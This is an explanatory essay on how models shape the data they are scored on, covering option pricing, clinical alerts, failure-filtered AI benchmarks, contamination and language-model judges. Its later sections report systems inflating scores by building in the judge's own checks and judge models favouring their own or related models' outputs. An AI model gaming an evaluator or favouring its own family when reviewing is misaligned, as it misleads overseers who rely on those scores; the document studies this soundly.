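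MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the market changed in ways that made the formula more accurate, partly because traders used it. In their account, the formula did not succeed by discovering an existing pattern in prices. Black sold sheets of prices computed from the formula, and traders used them to find options on the same share whose prices were inconsistent with each other. If one option had an implied volatility of 25% and another 35%, a trader would sell the second and buy the first to offset the risk. Enough of these trades would bring the two volatilities together, as the formula predicted.

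The formula also assumes that trading costs nothing, that investors can borrow freely at the safe interest rate, and that there is no penalty for selling borrowed shares. MacKenzie calls these assumptions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. They later became much more realistic, partly because of cheaper technology and free-market reforms, and partly because of the formula itself. The exchange's lawyer credited it with ending the suspicion that options were a form of gambling, which helped the market grow. US rules banned investors from buying shares entirely on credit, but regulators exempted professional option traders whose shareholdings stayed close to the amount the theory recommended, so using the formula made its assumption about borrowing true for those traders.

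Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured how well the formula fitted. For two options that differed only in strike price, Rubinstein found the volatility that made the formula's percentage error the same size for both. Any other volatility would make one of the errors bigger, so the formula had to misprice at least one option by at least this much.

| Options | Period | Smallest possible error |
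|---|---|---|
| 30 individual shares | 1976–78 | about 2% |
| S&P 500 index | 1986 | 0.7% |
| S&P 500 index | 1987 | 1.6% |
| S&P 500 index | 1988 | 7.0% |
| S&P 500 index | 1989 | 7.7% |
| S&P 500 index | 1990 | 11.2% |
| S&P 500 index | 1991 | 13.1% |
| S&P 500 index | 1992 | 15.3% |

The index figures compare call options with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index, while the 1976–78 figure covers various pairs of options on single shares. The drop from 2% to 0.7% therefore does not show that the fit improved, but the fit clearly worsened after 1987.

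On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%, as MacKenzie (2006) recounts in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. The formula assumes that share prices follow a random walk in which huge one-day falls almost never happen. On that assumption, the probability of the day's fall in S&P index futures was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Afterwards, traders charged much more for options that would pay out in another crash. In 1986, implied volatility had ranged from about 18.5% at low strike prices to 17% at high ones, and by 1992 it ranged from 19% to 12.5%.

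### Did the formula change the market?

The formula may have been right all along, and traders may have taken a few years to learn this. MacKenzie replies that its fit to market prices would not then have worsened after the 1987 crash. This is a good argument, provided that the prices after the crash were not mistakes. If they were, traders could have made large profits by selling index options with low strike prices and buying ones with high strike prices. Rubinstein thought such easy profits very unlikely but did not test for them.

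The new exchange may also have changed option prices more than the formula did. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) examines McDonald's, one of the first 16 companies whose options traded there. Before the exchange opened, implied volatility was on average 16.2 percentage points above the share's actual volatility. Afterwards the gap was 1.2 points. The gap narrowed soon after the opening, and there was no similar change when an advertisement offered traders a calculator for the formula. Mixon accepts that the formula helped to bring prices closer to its predictions, but concludes that the exchange was the main cause.

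Some traders had priced options well long before either existed. Chambers and Saleuddin (2019), in *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton*, studied 135 options on copper and tin that the economist John Maynard Keynes traded between 1921 and 1931. The options' prices differed from the formula's by 15% on average, compared with about 12% in modern markets. Earlier studies of old share options had implied errors of 32% to 50%, but they relied heavily on advertised prices, at which perhaps nobody traded. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, conclude that investors in Johannesburg understood option pricing intuitively in the early twentieth century.

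These three studies mostly measure how expensive options were overall, but the main test of the formula is whether options with different strike prices have the same implied volatility. Keynes's options can't be used for this test because their strike prices all equalled the current market price. In Mixon's data, implied volatility varied with the strike price in the 1870s and again in 2001–04, whereas Rubinstein found little variation in 1976–78 and 1986. The variation was small when traders were using the formula to find and profit from it, which supports MacKenzie and Millo. However, Mixon's older data include the financial crisis of 1873, and the newer data come after the crash of 1987, so fear of another crash may explain some of the difference.

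The most plausible account is that the exchange lowered option prices overall, and trading on the formula evened out the differences between strike prices. The two effects are hard to separate completely because the exchange opened in the year the formula appeared and its traders were the ones using it.

Anyone who tested the formula against Chicago prices in 1978 was therefore partly testing whether traders used it. The formula did fit those prices closely, which was useful to someone who wanted to know what an option would sell for. But the fit was poor evidence about the risk of a crash, because traders who used the formula could not make share prices follow the random walk it assumed. Rubinstein notes that anyone who bought puts with low strike prices before the crash and held them through it would have made huge profits.

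### Scoring a model on data it helped to produce

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical framework for predictions that affect outcomes. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is how badly the model does on a case z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it helps to produce:

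PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

In ordinary machine learning, the distribution stays the same whichever model people use. Here, a different model brings different predictions and also different cases.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would produce. It is performatively stable if no alternative would do better on the data it produced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains stability as meaning that this data cannot disprove that the model is the best.

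A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose an agency publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, and worried customers withdraw their money when the forecast is high:

chance of failure = 20% + 0.6 × published forecast

The agency scores each forecast by its squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0.

| Published forecast | Banks that fail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
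| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The 50% forecast is stable. Half the banks fail, so an analyst who saw only this data would find nothing to correct. But the forecast has the largest error of any the agency could publish.

If the agency starts at 0% and keeps resetting its forecast to the latest failure rate, it will publish 20%, then 32%, then 39%, approaching 50%. Each update fits the forecast to the old data but increases both the error and the number of failures. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that methods for finding stable models can in this way end up at the highest performative risk.

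Even the performatively optimal forecast may not be the one people want. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have equally low errors, but four times as many banks fail after a forecast of 100%. An evaluator who cares about bank failures has to include them in the loss function along with prediction error.

### Alerts that look worse because they work

In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title term for cases where using a model undermines the model's assumptions. A hospital alert can do something similar if its prediction assumes that patients will receive their usual care, but the alert leads staff to change that care.

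Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate under usual care. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of these deteriorations, so the hospital's records show only 20. The alert's precision is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate:

under usual care: 50 ÷ 100 = 50%

in the records: 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

The alert seems much less precise because it worked. Twenty patients really did deteriorate, so the measurement itself hasn't changed, as it would have in instrumentation. But a useless alert would have left the same records if it had flagged 100 patients, only 20 of whom were ever in danger, and helped none of them.

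The alert's sensitivity, the share of all deteriorations it flags, also appears to fall. If another 25 patients deteriorated without being flagged, the alert flagged 50 of the 75 patients who would have deteriorated under usual care, or 67%. In the records, it flagged 20 of 45, or 44%.

Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The new model would predict a 20% risk for patients like these. If the hospital flags only patients whose risk is above 30%, staff would no longer treat them early, and 50 in every 100 would deteriorate. The next round of retraining would raise the predicted risk to 50%, and the alerts would return. The predictions would never stabilize, because a high predicted risk leads to early treatment, which lowers the actual risk, and the lower prediction that follows ends that treatment.

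*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop in blood pressure, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

A prediction can also make itself come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in medicine. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die even with intensive treatment, when only 60 of them would. If doctors believe the model and limit treatment, 90 might die. The model's precision would then rise from 60% to 90% because 30 people died who could have lived, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would have more reason to trust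 it.

Studies of deployed models show how much a hospital's handling of alerts can affect a model's measured accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in one regional health system. Many hospitals temporarily mute repeated alerts so that staff don't start ignoring them. When the researchers simulated muting, the model's AUC fell to 0.53. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers think early false alarms, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, had muted the alerts closer to onset.

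That result concerns which alerts staff would see and does not show how often treatment prevented the predicted outcome. To estimate that, evaluators need to know what would have happened to similar patients without the alert. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European regulators stress monitoring deployed models but do not specify how to detect declining performance. A hospital that monitored only precision might see it fall from 50% to 20% and switch off an alert that was preventing 30 deteriorations for every 100 patients flagged.

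### Withholding some alerts at random

One remedy is to hide the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. The model still calculates their risk, but staff give their usual care without seeing the result. For example, if the model flags 1,000 patients, the hospital might hide 100 of the alerts.

| | Patients | Deteriorate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see the alert | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Hospital hides the alert | 100 | 50 | 50% |

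The 50% is the alert's precision under usual care, and the 30-percentage-point difference is the benefit of showing it. With the useless alert, 20% of each group would deteriorate.

Hiding the alerts means that 30 of the 100 patients deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it. Hiding only 20 alerts would reduce the expected number to 6, but would widen the 95% confidence interval for the alert's precision from roughly 40–60% to 28–72%.

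Hiding an alert from staff for some patients is easiest to justify when the alert is new and nobody knows whether it helps. It may distract staff, cause unnecessary treatment or, like the model that predicted deaths, lead doctors to give up too soon. In that last case, the patients whose predictions are hidden are better off. Once there is good evidence that the alert prevents serious harm, hiding it for any patient just to keep the accuracy figures up to date is hard to defend. Staff may also refuse to work without the alert, as METR's programmers refused to work without AI.

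The hospital could instead run the model silently before launch. This would measure the model's precision under usual care without withholding alerts that staff already use, but the figure would become outdated as patients and treatments changed. After launch, the hospital could hide alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who probably benefit least from them. That would reduce the harm but leave the alert's effect on the sickest patients unknown.

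Random withholding would also overstate the hospital's gain from adopting the alert if nurses had come to rely on it and checked patients less often when it didn't go off. The Polish endoscopists may have come to rely on their AI in a similar way.

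## Exam questions chosen by what models get wrong

AI models can affect a test before it is finished, because the people who build benchmarks often choose questions that current models get wrong. They give each candidate question to several models and discard it if the models answer it correctly.

Older tests keep becoming too easy for models, so some test makers choose questions that models get wrong. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish them. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its index for this reason.

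### How Humanity's Last Exam was filtered

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name. The two organisations and the exam's contributors later published a fuller account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in *Nature* (2026).

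Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds. Before submitting a question, experts had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

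The experts made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these and narrowed them to about 6,000. The organisers and expert reviewers then approved 2,500 for the public exam and kept others for a private set.

### What the filter does to scores

Suppose a benchmark's makers have 1,000 candidate questions. Models A and B can each answer 400 of them correctly, and B is equally likely to answer a question correctly whether or not A can. The makers keep only the 600 questions that A fails.

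| | Score on all 1,000 questions | Score on the 600 that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Model B | 400 (40%) | about 240 (40%) |

The models are equally able, but B scores 40 points higher on the finished test. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking is Broken* that Humanity's Last Exam is unfair in this way, because it penalises the models its makers used as filters and gives any new model an artificial advantage.

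The size of the advantage depends on how many questions both models can answer. If A could also answer 200 of B's 400 questions, B would score 200 out of 600, or 33%. If both models could answer the same 400, B would score zero too.

The filter also makes progress look faster. If A's successor can answer everything A could plus 100 more questions, the score rises from 40% to 50% on the full set, but from 0% to 17% on the filtered test. Later gains also look larger, because each extra question is one of 600 instead of one of 1,000.

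### From 8% to 74%

When the exam came out, Scale AI announced that current models could answer fewer than 10% of its questions. The *Nature* paper gives these scores:

| Model | Used as a filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
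| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

The best score on the full exam in early 2025 was o1's 8.0%. The four models used to filter the questions started with low scores almost entirely because of the filtering. If they had repeated the answers they gave during filtering, they would have got every short-answer question wrong, however much they knew.

The models scored above zero partly because their answers vary. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will fail about 50 when the makers apply the filter, and those 50 stay in the exam. When it takes the finished exam, it will answer about 25 of them correctly. The exam's makers say the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

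It is hard to say how the models would have done without the filter, which rejected about 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts. If each attempt was a different question, and each rejected question was answered correctly by at least one of the six models, the best model answered between a sixth of the rejected questions and all of them, or 14% to 81% of all attempts. This range is rough because some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. The experts were also trying to write questions that models would fail, so even the full set of attempts was not a neutral sample of expert knowledge.

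The advantage for new models seems to have been much smaller than in the invented example. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were not used to filter the questions, yet they scored about the same as o1. This suggests that models from different companies tended to fail the same questions. But if these two models were weaker than o1 overall, the filtering could have hidden the difference.

Scores have since risen sharply. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. The filter cannot explain most of that rise, because it removed questions that models from 2024 could answer but did not help a model from 2026 answer the rest. Most of the rise also came after GPT-5's 25.3%, and neither GPT-5 nor Fable 5.2 was used to filter the questions.

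The number of points gained is harder to interpret. In the invented example, a model that could answer the 400 questions A got right and 74.2% of the other 600 would score 84.5% on the full set. Its gain over A would be 74.2 points on the filtered test but 44.5 on the full set. Tools such as web search and exam answers leaked since 2025 may also have raised Fable 5.2's score.

Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. In the makers' final audit, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers. If all of those answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, so 74.2% would be close to the limit. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, because the model would have to give the same wrong answers as the key.

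The makers have since produced a refined version, HLE-Diamond, which replaced the original in Artificial Analysis's (2026) index in October. It has 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it that month. This score cannot be compared with scores on the original exam, because removing faulty questions tends to raise scores and removing easy ones lowers them. Testing the same model on both versions would show how much the scores differ.

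### An exam of easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built Humanity's First Exam at Google to test whether models can reliably answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues tried each question four times on each of five models and kept it if any model made at least one mistake. They then wrote similar versions of each question, accepting a version only if one of those models, or one of two newer ones, got it wrong at least once. Four people also tried each original question, and it stayed in only if at least three solved it. After further checks, 136 groups of four similar questions remained, or 544 questions.

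This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Even if each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would have a 46% chance of being included, because one mistake in 20 total tries was enough. High scores are therefore possible, and the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, by estimating how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86%. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 72% of the time. The best models did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

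Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam contains more of the models' weak spots than ordinary use would, because a question that no model ever missed could not get in. The 86% therefore does not mean that models are inconsistent on 14% of everyday questions. The exam does show that many of these weaknesses persist in newer models, because none of the 18 models in the main comparison was used to select the questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 failed the same version.

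The choice of filter models may have affected the ranking. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of their company's older models, this would favour OpenAI, whose models came first, second and fourth. The overlap between different companies' errors suggests that any advantage was limited.

Selection also raised the human scores. Individual people correctly answered 80.3% of the candidate questions and 90.8% of those that stayed in the exam. Part of this increase was automatic, because Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hardest. The best models still did better than individual people on a single try. The exam cannot show whether people are more consistent than models, because each person answered each question only once.

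### Answers that leak into training data

Publishing a benchmark makes it easier for others to check but also creates a risk of contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer without being able to work it out. If a model could answer 40% of an exam's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them, its score is

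20% + (40% × 80%) = 52%

Wohnig and colleagues cite a 2023 audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, an older benchmark covering many subjects, in 57% of cases. This was well above chance, though GPT-4 may have worked out some of the answers.

Humanity's First Exam provides newer evidence of a related problem. In 8% of wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, they gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though Kelly and colleagues had changed an important detail. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the errors. Memory lowered the models' scores here but would have helped them on the original riddle. The result does not measure how much leaked benchmark answers raise scores.

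Humanity's Last Exam tried to remove questions whose answers were easy to find online. It looked for questions that models could answer with web search but not without it, and these were checked by hand. Models' scores were similar afterwards, so easy web searches probably explained little of the early results. But the exam's own questions and answers have now been online for almost two years, and a model with web access might find them unless its developer blocks the relevant pages.

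A much higher score on the public questions than on the private ones would suggest contamination. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions, and 60% of the Artificial Analysis index now uses private questions or answers.

Private tests still require trust in whoever can see them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) discusses FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI agreed, but only verbally, not to train its model on the problems. Outsiders had little way of checking whether OpenAI kept the agreement, though this does not show that OpenAI broke it.

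### Questions and answers written by models

Benchmark makers can also use models to write questions or answer keys. If a model writes the key and gets 5% of the answers wrong, it can score 100% by repeating its mistakes, while a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%. Related models might share some of the mistakes and score too high as well.

Models can also supply a question's images. Humanity's First Exam has 316 questions with images, and Google's Gemini generated most of the images. Kelly and colleagues found no sign that this gives Gemini models a systematic advantage in interpreting them, since the models with the highest consistency on image questions were not Google's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 8.0 points less consistent on image questions than on text questions, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen was 45.5 points less consistent.

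This is weak evidence that Gemini models had no advantage. OpenAI's best models may be so much better at interpreting images that they would win even if the Gemini models had some help. A better test would compare how each model does on Gemini's images and on ordinary photographs of similar scenes. If switching to photographs lowered the Gemini models' scores more than the others', that would suggest an advantage.

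### Why makers filter questions anyway

Filtering saves a lot of expert time. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had about 13,000 questions to consider instead of up to 70,000. Filtering also removes questions that every model can answer, which do not help rank the models because they add the same amount to every score.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a formula:

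d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here d is how well a question distinguishes between models, θ is its difficulty, and c is the ability of the best current models. φ is highest when θ equals c and falls if the question is too easy or too hard. z measures how predictable the question has become through contamination or training for the test, and at z = 1 the question provides no information about ability.

The formula supports removing easy questions, but it also shows the drawback of keeping only questions that every model fails. Humanity's Last Exam at first distinguished poorly between models because most scored below 10%. It became more informative as models improved and will become less so as they approach the limit set by its answer key. If, as Esposito and Zhang assume, harder questions cost increasingly more to write, each replacement for a saturated exam would be more expensive than the last.

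This is a good defence of using the exam to compare later models with one another and to track progress on the same questions. It does not make comparisons between filter models and new models fair, or make 8% an estimate of how much expert knowledge models had in early 2025.

Makers could correct much of this by keeping a random sample of the questions they would otherwise reject. In the invented example, they could add 40 of the 400 questions that A answered and count each one ten times. A would then score 400 out of 1,000, and B's expected score would be the same. The makers would need only 640 questions, though the sample would add some random error to B's score.

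Filtering again for each new edition can also hide progress. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the launch included a contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the best models still fail. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the makers replace 60 of those 80 with new ones that it fails. Its score falls to 20%. If a better model then answers 80 questions correctly in the new edition, the best published score is 80% in both years. Readers can see the improvement only if the makers also publish the old model's 20% on the new edition.

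## Language models as judges of search systems

Language models also grade the work of other AI systems. In search, the same model can help a system choose documents and later grade those choices.

### How people grade search results

A search system takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. To compare systems, researchers collect relevance judgments, which record how useful a document is for a given query. For the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams try their systems on the same queries and submit the ranked lists, called runs. Assessors then grade documents, for example from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

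A common score, NDCG, gives a relevant document less credit the further down the list it appears, and divides the total by that of the best possible order. A system that ranks the only relevant document first scores 1. If it ranks that document third, it scores

1 ÷ log₂(3 + 1) = 0.5

Grading search results takes a lot of reading. The 2023 data used in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) contain nearly 19,000 human grades for just 82 queries, and the collection has 138 million passages. Assessors therefore usually read only documents that some participating system ranked highly, a practice called pooling.

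Pooling makes even human judgments depend on the systems that took part. If a later system finds good documents outside the pool, it gets no credit for them. Meng and colleagues tested eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder the results of an initial search. In the 2019 data, assessors had graded at least 96% of the top ten documents from one family, RankLLaMA, but only 81–85% of those from a newer family, Rank1. Rank1 scored lower, and Meng and colleagues think the missing grades are a likely reason.

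### The case for judge models

A judge model can grade any document immediately, including those outside the pool. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists scale and low cost among the main reasons researchers give for using judge models. People judged only 27 of the 301 queries in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for documents and write answers from them.

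The track also used UMBRELA, an open-source version of a grading tool built for Microsoft's search engine Bing. It prompts a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o, to grade each document. Upadhyay and colleagues compared how UMBRELA and human assessors ranked the track's 75 runs, using Kendall's tau:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The rankings of runs based on UMBRELA and on fully manual judgments had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means they agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments for comparing runs.

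A judge model can rank systems well even if it often disagrees with people about individual documents. Meng and colleagues report that UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors on individual documents was only 0.42 to 0.50 (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet its rankings of systems correlated closely with the human rankings, with a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure. For example, if a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of every system's good documents, all the scores fall but the order stays the same.

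This is a good defence of using judge models on systems like those in the comparison. Human ratings are also imperfect, and raters' standards can drift. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this also weakens the defence, because agreement with unreliable ratings is weak evidence that a model judges well. A bigger problem is that the judge's errors may stop cancelling out once some systems use the judge themselves.

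### When a system selects by the judge

Suppose a judge model labels 100 documents relevant, and people agree about 80 of them. A system that returns exactly those 100 documents scores 100% using the model's labels and 80% using people's. A second system returns a different set of 100 documents, of which the model labels 75 relevant and people label 85 relevant. The first system therefore scores 25 points higher than the second using the model's labels, but 5 points lower using people's.

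The first system may still have improved by using the judge. If its earlier selection scored 70% under both the judge and people, the change is:

rise in the judge's score = real gain + inflation

30 = 10 + 20

This inflation occurs because the system has started to make the same mistakes as the judge. An anchor would not reveal it, because the judge's standard has not changed.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* uses BM25, a classic method of ranking documents by keywords, to illustrate the problem. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would accept that as proof that it is a perfect search system.

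### How much is gain and how much is inflation?

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe two runs that a team submitted to the 2024 track to test this. For the first, the team pooled documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. UMBRELA ranked this run 5th, but human assessors ranked it 28th. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so a system can benefit without copying the judge exactly.

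The team's second run used a language model to re-rank the track's baseline run. Re-ranking moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's judgments and from 9th to 4th by human judgments, so most of the apparent improvement seems to have been real. The amount of inflation evidently depends on how a system uses the judge.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team adopting UMBRELA by re-ranking all 75 runs with its grades. They compared UMBRELA's judgments of the new runs with the human judgments.

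| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, re-ranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs on which UMBRELA and people disagreed rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five re-ranked runs, tau was −0.40, so UMBRELA put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

The rankings at the very top are weak evidence, though, because they rest on 27 queries and Clarke and Dietz give no margins of error. UMBRELA's ranking of the best 20 runs already differed a lot from the human ranking before the re-ranking, so circularity explains only a small part of the difference. Re-ranking every run with the same grades also makes the runs more alike, which would make them harder to rank even for a fair judge.

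The scores are clearer evidence of inflation. UMBRELA gave twelve re-ranked runs NDCG scores above 0.95, while human assessors' judgments gave them 0.68 to 0.72, a gap of at least 0.23. Some of that gap may have existed before re-ranking, since UMBRELA had also scored some of the original runs higher than people did. Scores based on human judgments also consistently improved after re-ranking, but Clarke and Dietz show these gains only in a chart, without giving the average. Their experiment shows that re-ranking improved the runs and that UMBRELA's final scores were much too high, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the increase was inflation.

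A later experiment shows how a judge's scores can stop distinguishing between systems. For *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports with citations and discards any sentence that fails the judge's own citation check. In one TREC 2025 track, this filter raised the share of citations that the judge accepted from 0.83 to 0.99. Different versions of the filtered system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80.

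The two tracks used different tasks, so the difference between their scores does not measure the inflation. Some of the gain may also have been real. When team members compared a pair of reports by eye, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one found the citations more faithful in the report produced using the judge's checks.

### Why earlier agreement does not carry over

Upadhyay and colleagues measured agreement on runs that mostly did not contain the judge, so their tau of 0.89 is weak evidence about agreement in a later year when many systems contain it. Teams don't have to cheat for this to happen. If re-ranking with a judge model gives people better results, a good developer will adopt it.

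*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises against using a judge if the systems being evaluated may contain the same procedure as the judge or a closely related one. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when companies don't disclose how their systems work.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that hidden labels, varied prompts and panels of judges offer only temporary protection, because developers can build all of them into their systems. It recommends checking the judge against new human judgments of the current systems in every round, since human judgment is the one thing developers cannot build in. This last claim is too strong, because developers can train a model to predict human ratings, as they do in RLHF, and the resulting system may learn to exploit people's mistakes. New human judgments are still valuable because a system cannot look them up while choosing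 its documents, and because people are less likely than a copy of the judge to share all of the judge's mistakes.

### Self-preference

Judge models can favour certain systems even if nobody deliberately builds the judge into those systems. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, higher than it deserves.

Meng and colleagues used re-rankers to judge one another and found that each tended to rank itself first, followed by others from the same family. The smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each ranked itself first and the other second, so at least one had the order wrong. Under human judgments the two were almost level, at 0.457 and 0.451 on the 2019 data.

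Judges may also favour systems that work in a similar way to themselves. In Meng and colleagues' study, RankLLaMA and the older monoT5 family tended to rate themselves highest and each other second. Both rated Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, much lower. Balog, Metzler and Qin's *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), as quoted by Clarke and Dietz, found that judge models have "a clear and substantial bias in favor of LLM-based rankers".

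Re-rankers are an extreme case of self-preference, because a re-ranker that judges its own list applies nearly the same test twice. Self-preference is harder to measure in written answers, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.0 and a rival's 7.0. If a trusted panel gives them 7.6 and 6.7, most of the one-point difference reflects quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting such a trusted score, or "gold judgment", from the judge's score for its own answer:

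8.0 − 7.6 = 0.4

But this judge also scores the rival 0.3 higher than the panel does, so it is somewhat lenient towards everyone and favours itself by only the extra 0.1.

Self-preference is also hard to measure because judges make more mistakes on hard questions, which they are also likely to answer wrongly themselves. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the figures were 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference would be evidence of self-preference, and the other 35 points would be ordinary error.

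In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score models' selections instead of their writing, which removed clues from writing style. When the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, a small bias against the judges' own selections remained.

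In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections of equal quality as the judge's own or another's. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "self" and lower scores to those labelled "other", whether or not the labels were true. This suggests that some self-preference depends on apparent authorship. Removing names from written answers may not prevent this bias if the judge can still recognise its own style.

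Based on these methods, simple comparisons probably exaggerate self-preference because they count some real quality and some confusion as bias, but this does not show that self-preference is rare. *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of judge panels, reviews earlier work, including studies that still found a preference for the judge's own model family after adjusting for quality. The size of the bias matters for any use of judge models, including safety work in which developers have models review others from the same family.

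### Favouring models trained on the judge's output

Developers often use a strong model to write training data for another model, called the student. Preference leakage happens when a model acting as judge favours students trained on its own output. The student may have picked up the judge's style and other patterns, even if a different company built it.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested this by using three strong models both to write training data and to act as judges. Each model answered the same prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. They chose student models that had not had instruction training, because it might already have exposed them to another model's output. The judges then compared pairs of students on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and tended to favour their own students.

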